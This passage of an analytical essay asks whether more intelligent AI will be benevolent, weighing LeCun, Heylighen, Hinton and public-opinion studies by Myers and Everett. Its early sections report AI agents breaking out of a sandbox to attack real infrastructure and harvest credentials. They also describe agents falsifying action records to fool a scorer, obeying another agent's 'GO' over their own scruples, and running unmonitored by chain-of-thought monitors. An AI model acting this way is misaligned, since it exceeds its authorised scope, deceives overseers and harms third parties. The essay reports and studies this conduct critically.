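LeCun was unmoved. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor supervision and design, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

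OpenAI's own findings support much of this. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related failure in early July did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in the exercises more than a hundredfold.

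LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what they were asked is weaker. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, but they still broke into real systems.

Perhaps LeCun meant that the agents pursued the result their training had rewarded, regardless of their instructions. That is a plausible account of what happened, but Russell made the same point with the coffee robot. If LeCun meant this, he has conceded that point and is relying entirely on the claim about safeguards.

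A leak in a sandbox explains how an agent got out, but not why it then attacked a company that had nothing to do with its exercise. It is also unclear how easily better engineering would have stopped the leaks. OpenAI says it had tested this sandbox and the agents combined several flaws nobody had known about. On 8 July, OpenAI finished rebuilding the software the agents had been using to communicate, and the agents had a new message board the same day.

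The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a diagnosis similar to LeCun's and held OpenAI's management responsible. *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, a column in Argentina's Perfil, points out that the two men drew opposite conclusions. LeCun inferred that there was nothing to fear, and Bessent that the companies must answer for what their agents do. Bessent's conclusion follows more naturally, because if preventing harm depends on good management, bad management at a leading company is a reason for concern.

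### Harm for the sake of a task

People who accept instrumental convergence read the incident differently. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one. A reader replied that the explanation might simply be that an agent trying very hard to complete its task can find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence the evaluator.

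This explains why the trouble was concentrated among agents with impossible exercises, and why they collected passwords and access. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own exercises and sought whatever might be useful to the group, including information, credentials and access to more systems. These are close to the means Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted.

The agents hid things for a similar reason. At least 20 per cent of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer and never about fooling people. But people relied on those records too, so a false entry could have misled them whatever its purpose.

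Some of the agents' behaviour does not fit the theory well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that risked ruining their own attempts so that others could learn from the results. An agent that wanted only a high score for itself would not normally do that, although some of these agents had little to lose because they already expected the scorer to fail them. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on certain tasks, and it thinks they carried the habit over to situations where it was inappropriate.

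The agents also took orders from one another. One stopped because it recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its exercise. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. It may have been acting on something like the drive to submit that LeCun had hoped machines would have, but it was submitting to another agent, which had no authority to give permission.

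Training may also explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the limits of the system had become more frequent as the run went on. The training had then reinforced this behaviour. The agents may therefore have been repeating what had worked before rather than working out the best way to reach a goal. The difference matters for preventing another attack. Engineers can try to train out a habit they have noticed, but if the behaviour comes from any sufficiently determined pursuit of a task, removing one version of it will not be enough.

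The evidence about the agents' motives is provisional. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

Neither reading attributes the attack to hatred or a lust for power, and both imply that proper isolation and monitoring could have stopped it. They differ over how far anyone can rely on such measures as agents get better at defeating them. Even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough for a company that runs so many agents. Suppose ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced the share of agents that would break out from one in ten to one in a thousand. In a batch of 20,000, 20 agents would still break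 out, and in July a single agent started the main message board. The monitors would have to catch all 20, or at least the first before it told the others.

### Whether AI is clever enough to be dangerous

Most of LeCun's public remarks that autumn had little to do with dominance. He was responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called for slower AI development. He told Fortune that Amodei was "deluded" and complained of "paranoia" among effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that worries about AI. Even if he was right about the people giving the warning, the warning could still be correct.

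His better argument was about capability. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports a talk in Paris on 16 September, where he said that large language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He accepted that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge eventually, but not within three years. Alliancy pointed out that if language models are harmless because they do not understand the physical world, then the machines to worry about would seem to be the world models that LeCun himself intends to build. He told the conclave in India that world models would be both more powerful and more controllable than language models. If so, his case for their safety rests on control, not on a lack of intelligence.

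In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) quotes him as saying that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity and mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. He said developers can adjust language models to avoid giving dangerous answers. He thought developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft if there were suitable standards.

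But software is a large exception when the worry is that agents will break into computers. The July attack also consisted of actions, so a model that refuses dangerous questions in a chat might still have joined it. LeCun is right that nothing in the attack came close to controlling humanity. He also argued that AI improves gradually, field by field, which rules out the sudden arrival of an all-powerful machine. Gradual progress would give people a chance to learn from smaller accidents, as aircraft designers did. OpenAI had smaller accidents in May and June but did not learn from them in time.

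### Values that come with the text

In August, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen published a more ambitious defence, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Like Pinker and LeCun, he traces the urge to dominate to natural selection. Because developers select AI systems for usefulness, he expects these systems to be slavish rather than domineering. This only partly reassures him, because a chatbot that flatters people can also encourage their delusions.

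He then goes further than LeCun and argues that a capable machine must have something like human values. His reason is the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which of the countless facts and possibilities in a situation matter. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the number of possible games is:

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

According to Heylighen, a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, more than the number of particles in the universe. No computer could check them all, so any working intelligence has to ignore nearly everything, and Heylighen says that its values determine what it notices. Animals got their values from evolution, while language models get theirs from human writing, in which "Killing innocent people is" usually leads to a word like "wrong". He concludes that language models give ethical answers by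 default and that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

Heylighen is right that a mind needs some method of deciding what is relevant, but that method need not be moral. A chess program beats every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. It chooses which lines to pursue by how good the resulting positions are for its side. A paperclip maximiser could likewise focus on whatever had helped it make paperclips before.

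He also uses the frame problem against instrumental convergence. A machine that set out to eliminate every obstacle to its goal would have to consider an endless list of them, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and then every way its remedies might interfere with one another. This is a good argument against a machine that plans perfectly, but a burglar needs only a way past the door in front of him, not a list of all possible obstacles. The agents in July also had no complete plan, and got in by trying things and sharing what worked.

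The incident also tests his claim about default ethics. He is probably right that a present-day language model, asked to design a paperclip factory, would never propose feeding people into it. The agents also seem to have absorbed human moral ideas. According to Wijk and colleagues, they realised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of the exercise, but joined in because it might help the group's research into cheating. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and added "Yet goal solution." The agents could recognise that the attack was wrong, but most were not motivated enough to refrain from it.

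Some agents refused. One wrote that the others' behaviour was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. These refusals are the best evidence for Heylighen from the incident, since they suggest that values from human writing can guide what an agent does as well as what it says. But nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so the agents that refused were presumably no more intelligent than those that took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent quickly joined.

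Heylighen writes that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning, citing Takemoto's study of driverless-car dilemmas among others. That evidence is also about competence. He concedes that an agent trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss with, and he wants developers to train models not to do such things. Such an agent would be seeking power over someone as a means to its task, so he accepts a small-scale version of instrumental convergence.

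Heylighen also warns against letting AI agents copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favour those that spread fastest, and they might evolve values of their own and compete with people for electricity. Since he thinks intelligent machines could come to have goals that conflict with human ones in this way, he objects mainly to people applying the orthogonality thesis to today's language models, and less to the thesis itself.

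### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, also wants machines to care about people, but he doesn't expect intelligence to make them care. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI. He said a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He thought trying to keep AI submissive would fail because machines much smarter than people would find ways around it. He admitted he did not know how to build the instinct.

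Hinton's reason is instrumental convergence. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" even if no malicious person is involved. Hinton said that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal somebody gives them, rather than human well-being.

Hinton's gentle machine resembles the one Pinker imagined developing "along female lines", but Hinton thinks somebody has to make it gentle. His proposal is therefore a form of the safeguards claim and is compatible with the orthogonality thesis.

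One problem with the comparison to mothers is that a mother serves her baby's interests as she sees them and overrules it when she thinks it is wrong. The baby can make her get up in the night, but it can't make her hand over the scissors. Similarly, the self-driving car should ignore a toddler who reaches for the off switch. People who lived under a machine like that might be safe and well looked after but have very little say in anything. Another problem is that mothers mostly favour their own children, so developers would have to decide whom the machine should favour.

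Care does have one advantage over a list of prohibitions. A mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her child, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. A machine that really cared about people would have the same reason to protect its concern for them, so instrumental convergence would help keep it kind. But if developers got that concern slightly wrong, the machine would have just as much reason to stop them from correcting it.

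## Why people infer goodness from intelligence

Unlike Hinton, many members of the public expect a more intelligent machine to care more about people, at least to some extent. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) describe nine studies in which they told people in the UK how intelligent an AI was and asked how moral they thought it would be. They report 3,895 participants in total, although the figures for the individual studies add up to 3,913. They pre-registered all nine studies by recording their plans in advance, so readers can check whether they changed the main analyses after seeing the results.

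### Tom and OmegaAI

After four pilots, Myers and Everett ran five main studies with an imaginary AI called OmegaAI and an imaginary man called Tom. In Study 1a, each of the 695 participants read about either OmegaAI or Tom. Some read that experts had run many tests and found the agent's intelligence to be either extremely high or very low. Others read the same about its morality. Everyone then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the agent to be, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

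In Study 1b, 739 people rated an agent twice, either an AI called OmegaAI or a human called Tom. They first read that the agent had very low intelligence or very low morality. They then read that an advance in machine learning (for OmegaAI) or a pill (for Tom) had dramatically raised that trait. The story changed only one trait, so participants who also raised their rating of the other presumably inferred one from the other. But they may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and changed their second rating to match. Study 1a avoids this problem because nobody in it rated the same agent twice.

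Both studies found the effect. In Study 1a, participants gave OmegaAI an average of 2.55 for morality when it had low intelligence and 3.49 when it had high intelligence. Tom's average rose from 4.25 to 4.85. Myers and Everett report the overall effect of intelligence as a partial eta squared of 0.11, which is this ratio:

Variation due to intelligence ÷ (variation due to intelligence + unexplained variation) = 0.11

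Intelligence accounts for 11 per cent of the variation that remains after setting aside the difference between Tom and OmegaAI. The rest is disagreement among people who read the same description. The difference between Tom and OmegaAI had a much larger effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.33. Participants thought Tom at his least intelligent was more moral than OmegaAI at its most intelligent. They also expected even the highly intelligent OmegaAI to be less moral than an average person.

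So these participants thought that a clever machine would be more moral than a stupid one, but not that it would be good. A low rating is also ambiguous, because "not at all moral" could describe either a person who does wrong or an object that can't make moral choices. They may have thought that a very stupid AI would have no morals, good or bad, and that a cleverer one would at least understand what morality is.

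### Understanding and caring

Armstrong once mocked the benevolence claim by asking how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. Myers and Everett put a similar question to the public in their last three studies. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards, so that a highly intelligent AI is one that "can more competently, creatively and effectively achieve its goals".

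They also divided morality into competence and motivation. For competence, they asked how well the agent knows moral norms, predicts the good and bad results of its actions, and explains why an action was right or wrong. For motivation, they asked how concerned it is to avoid harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how fair it is.

In Study 2a (353 participants), high intelligence raised OmegaAI's average rating for moral competence from 2.08 to 4.01. Inferring moral competence from intelligence is reasonable, since a better planner should also be better at predicting what people will object to. But high intelligence also raised OmegaAI's rating for moral motivation, from 2.77 to 4.03, and according to the orthogonality thesis, people should not infer an agent's motives from its intelligence.

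Study 2b used the sudden boost, with 362 participants. OmegaAI's rating for moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51, and Tom's rose from 3.94 to 4.78. Myers and Everett give the effect sizes as *d* = 1.07 for the AI and *d* = 0.56 for the human. Here *d* is the average rise divided by the standard deviation of the rises, which measures how much they differed from one participant to another:

OmegaAI: 1.75 ÷ 1.64 = 1.07

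Tom: 0.84 ÷ 1.5 = 0.56

If the changes in ratings followed a bell curve, about 86 per cent of participants would have rated OmegaAI's motivation higher after the boost, and about 71 per cent would have rated Tom's higher.

OmegaAI's larger rise may not show that people infer goodness from intelligence more readily in machines than in humans, because OmegaAI started lower and had further to rise. It still finished slightly below Tom. In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how much the intelligence boost would change each trait, using a slider from −50 ("drastically reduced") to 50 ("drastically increased") that they could leave at zero if they expected no change. On average, participants expected moral motivation to rise by about as much for the human (*d* = 0.89) as for the AI (*d* = 0.92).

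The participants may not have been mistaken about OmegaAI. The definition of intelligence doesn't specify OmegaAI's goals, and the AI systems most people know are assistants that companies designed to be helpful. Someone who assumed that OmegaAI had the goal of helping people could sensibly expect a more intelligent version to help them more. The fairness question also mentions being unbiased and impartial, which a person might take to mean making fewer errors.

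Myers and Everett consider whether participants trusted the developers to make the AI ethical. They think this is hard to reconcile with the results for Tom, whom nobody designed, and with stories in which only the machine's intelligence changes. But participants could have judged Tom and OmegaAI for different reasons. If they were relying on OmegaAI's developers, they were accepting the safeguards claim, not the benevolence claim. A stricter test would be to give OmegaAI a pointless goal, such as making paperclips, and ask participants whether a cleverer version would care more about people.

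### More trusted, but seldom less dangerous

People mostly did not think that intelligence made a machine safer, though they should have if they thought it made the machine good. These are the average ratings for the AI in the eight studies that used the seven-point scale. The first number in each pair is for low intelligence, or for the AI before the boost, and the second is for high intelligence, or after the boost. For Studies 2a and 2b, the morality column gives moral motivation.

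| Study | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A: forecasts about AI in general | 2.57 → 3.20 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Pilot B: an AI for vaccine research | 2.72 → 3.65 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C: boost to an AI like ChatGPT | 3.22 → 3.46 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
| Pilot D: boost to a basic autonomous AI | 2.68 → 3.12 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
| Study 1a | 2.55 → 3.49 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
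| Study 1b | 2.43 → 3.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a | 2.77 → 4.03 | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| Study 2b | 2.76 → 4.51 | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

Perceived morality rose every time. Perceived danger rose in three of the pilots, barely changed in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a, and fell slightly in Pilot B and Study 2b, where the evidence is weak. In Study 3, participants expected the boost to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

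Myers and Everett suggest that greater intelligence makes a machine seem more dangerous because it could do more harm, but also less dangerous because people expect it to have better intentions. Study 3 gives this some support. Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation tended to expect less danger, but those who expected a larger rise in moral competence did not.

The paper's discussion describes trust as rising in every study, but the supplement shows that it fell slightly in Pilot C, which comes closest to the public debate. Participants in Pilot C read about an AI comparable to ChatGPT that rapidly became superintelligent, whereas in Studies 1b and 2b the AI started with very low intelligence. People may trust a competent machine more than one that gets everything wrong, but trust it less if it becomes superintelligent.

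People may also mean something different by "trust" when they judge a machine. In Study 1a, participants who read that OmegaAI was highly intelligent trusted it 1.59 points more than those who read that it had low intelligence. Morality made almost the same difference, 1.58 points. For Tom, intelligence made a difference of 0.67 points and morality a difference of 4. People seem to have judged the man mainly by his character, but they may have judged the machine largely by its reliability, as they would a lift or a calculator.

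Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI models now tend to match human moral judgements more closely, but they attribute this largely to safety training. They worry that if the public credits intelligence instead, it may see less need for the training, which could make the inference less accurate. That could happen, but none of the nine studies asked participants whether they wanted less safety work, and most of the danger ratings suggest that people would still see a reason for it. The studies also measured opinions about an imaginary AI. Myers and Everett acknowledge that people might behave differently with a real one, and that people outside Britain might have different intuitions.

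### Clever villains and brain implants

Popular fiction often suggests the reverse, that intelligence makes people wicked. In *AI Will Make Us Smart And Robots Afraid*, Anderson (2015), a former editor-in-chief of *New Scientist*, cites the super-intelligent villains in James Bond films, who are "always ruthless and intent on world domination". Anderson was not surprised that people's first reaction to thinking machines was to see them as a threat.

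Anderson also argued that intelligent machines need not seek dominance. Human intelligence, he wrote, grew partly because people in large groups needed to manipulate and deceive one another, but engineers can create intelligence that has no needs or desires. He was more worried about who would own it. So he did not infer goodness from intelligence, but thought he was correcting an audience that inferred wickedness from it. Pinker and LeCun have presented their arguments in the same way.

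The British ratings suggest that this describes at best half of what the audience thinks. Many participants in Pilot D seem to have believed both that a cleverer machine would have better intentions and that it would be more dangerous. Anderson does not report how many villains and how many heroes are clever, and one hero, James Bond, usually outwits his enemies.

Experiments on moral reactions to brain implants offer more systematic evidence that high intelligence can put people off. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six of them. Participants generally approved of implants that relieved an ailment, and even of those that raised someone to the best human performance, but they objected more to superhuman enhancement. According to Myers and Everett, the experiments also linked superhuman ability with being seen as immoral and less than human.

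Myers and Everett suggest that implants offend people's sense of what is pure and natural, which would not apply to an AI. This fits Koverola and colleagues' finding that people more easily disgusted by sexual matters also tended to condemn the implants more. But the suggestion does not explain why participants in Study 1b thought Tom slightly more moral after he took a pill that gave him superhuman intelligence. Perhaps a pill seems less unnatural than an implant. Tom also starts with very low intelligence, so participants may have regarded the pill partly as a treatment, and people in the implant experiments approved of treatments.

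### A halo, or a lesson from human beings

In psychology, the *halo effect* is the tendency to let one good impression of a person improve other judgements of them. For instance, an employer who admires an applicant's confidence may also assume the applicant is honest. The effect could explain why people who hear that an AI is brilliant expect it to be kind.

Myers and Everett doubt that a halo is the whole explanation, because the effects were uneven. Intelligence raised moral competence more than moral motivation, and in some studies a boost to morality raised perceived intelligence more than a boost to intelligence raised perceived morality. This rules out a halo that improves every rating equally, but a halo could be stronger for some traits than for others. The danger ratings support their doubt better, because participants in Pilots C and D rated the machine both more moral and more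 dangerous, when a good impression alone should have made it seem safer.

People may instead be generalising from humans. The results for Tom show that participants also expect an intelligent person to be somewhat more moral, and they could be applying the same rule to machines. Aaronson openly generalised this way when he argued from the moral effects of education. The rule may still fail for machines, even if it is roughly right for people.

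Myers and Everett think that generalising from humans does not easily explain the larger effect for OmegaAI in Studies 1b and 2b, since a rule learned from people should not apply more strongly to machines. But Studies 1a and 3 found no clear difference of this kind, and Myers and Everett suggest a reason why a machine of very low intelligence might be rated lower than a man of very low intelligence. People may think that kindness comes naturally to humans, whatever their intelligence, whereas a machine would have to work out what is right by reasoning. Generalising from humans therefore remains the most plausible explanation of their results. Asking the same questions about animals or imaginary aliens, as Myers and Everett propose, would help to test it.

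The ordinary meaning of "intelligent" probably contributes too, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Participants in Studies 2a, 2b and 3 still inferred goodness from intelligence after reading a definition of intelligence that covered only achieving goals, though they may have ignored the definition.

### From harmless to kind

None of this explains very well why the belief persists in public debate, where speakers have usually had time to think about AI. Many of them claim only that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it makes a machine good. Their listeners may still take this to mean that the machine will be harmless or even friendly. Speakers can draw the same inference themselves, as Pinker did when he went from saying that intelligence does not produce alpha males to suggesting that AI might naturally develop along female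 lines.

The claim that smarter machines will be kind is hard to dislodge because people confuse it with the weaker claim that such machines need not seek power. When a critic attacks the first claim, a defender can reply that nobody meant more than the second. That reply is often fair, but people who found the stronger claim comforting may not notice that the defender has supported only the weaker one. Myers and Everett's experiments cannot show how often this happens, because participants were not asked whether a smarter machine would want power.

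*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists 35 arguments against worrying about AI and sorts them into categories. It puts "Superintelligence is Benevolence" among the ethical objections and the view that drives for self-preservation and control do not just appear among the technical ones, with LeCun as the example of the latter. Yampolskiy is right to list the benevolence claim and the no-dominance claim separately.

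Yampolskiy's entry on benevolence first describes people who expect superintelligent machines to be kind because humans became less violent as they advanced. It then adds a claim that belongs with LeCun's argument, that such machines will not develop goals nobody programmed into them. Yampolskiy answers both claims with the orthogonality thesis, which conflicts only with the first.

The benevolence claim is only one of Yampolskiy's 35 entries. Several others are versions of the claim that people will stay in control, for example because AI can be just a tool, because people can always turn it off, or because they can reprogram it if they don't like what it does. The list shows that the benevolence claim is familiar enough to have its own name, but not how many people believe it, since each objection gets one entry however common it is.

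Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". They answer Pinker's point that intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals by citing countless examples of intelligent humans behaving badly, though Pinker could say that such people were not being intelligent at the time. The survey is a useful collection of arguments, but it assumes that the sceptics are wrong before it examines their reasons, so it is weak evidence about why they believe what they do.

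### Experts are not the British public

Myers and Everett's experiments do not show why experts hold their views. A person who spends a few minutes reading about OmegaAI has to rely on intuition, whereas Aaronson, LeCun and Heylighen have given reasons that others can examine. These experts may share the public's intuition, and it may have made some of their arguments seem stronger to them than they are, but nobody has tested this. The belief that smarter machines will be kinder could also be true even if someone came to it through a halo effect.

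Yampolskiy suggests other causes, including conflicts of interest. He compares the AI industry with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. The comparison is a good reason to check what AI companies say about their own products. Conflicts of interest explain individuals' views less well, since Pinker does not sell AI, and Amodei runs a company that does but has called for slower development. Yampolskiy also cites the idea that people reject warnings about superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth. That might lead someone to deny that superintelligence is possible, but it does not explain well why anyone would accept that it is coming and expect it to be kind.

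The best available evidence about specialists suggests that few of them rely on the benevolence claim. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, started from 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to the standard arguments for worrying about AI. He used the language model Claude to extract their objections and turned the nine main ones into statements for a survey. None of the nine says that greater intelligence will make AI more moral. These three come closest to the subject:

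| Statement | Experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |

The first statement resembles Andreessen's comparison with a toaster, and the second is a version of the safeguards claim. Field had only 111 respondents, about 10 per cent of the people he emailed, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. The benevolence claim might also have come tenth on his list. Still, if many people who build AI were sceptical for that reason, it would probably have come up more often in the interviews.

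Field thinks that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among those who knew the idea well, 29 per cent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Respondents who were more familiar with the idea were also less likely to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. The worry may also have come before the familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about instrumental convergence.

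Field tested whether reading changes minds by giving each participant one of four short texts, including a piece by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Participants' opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.
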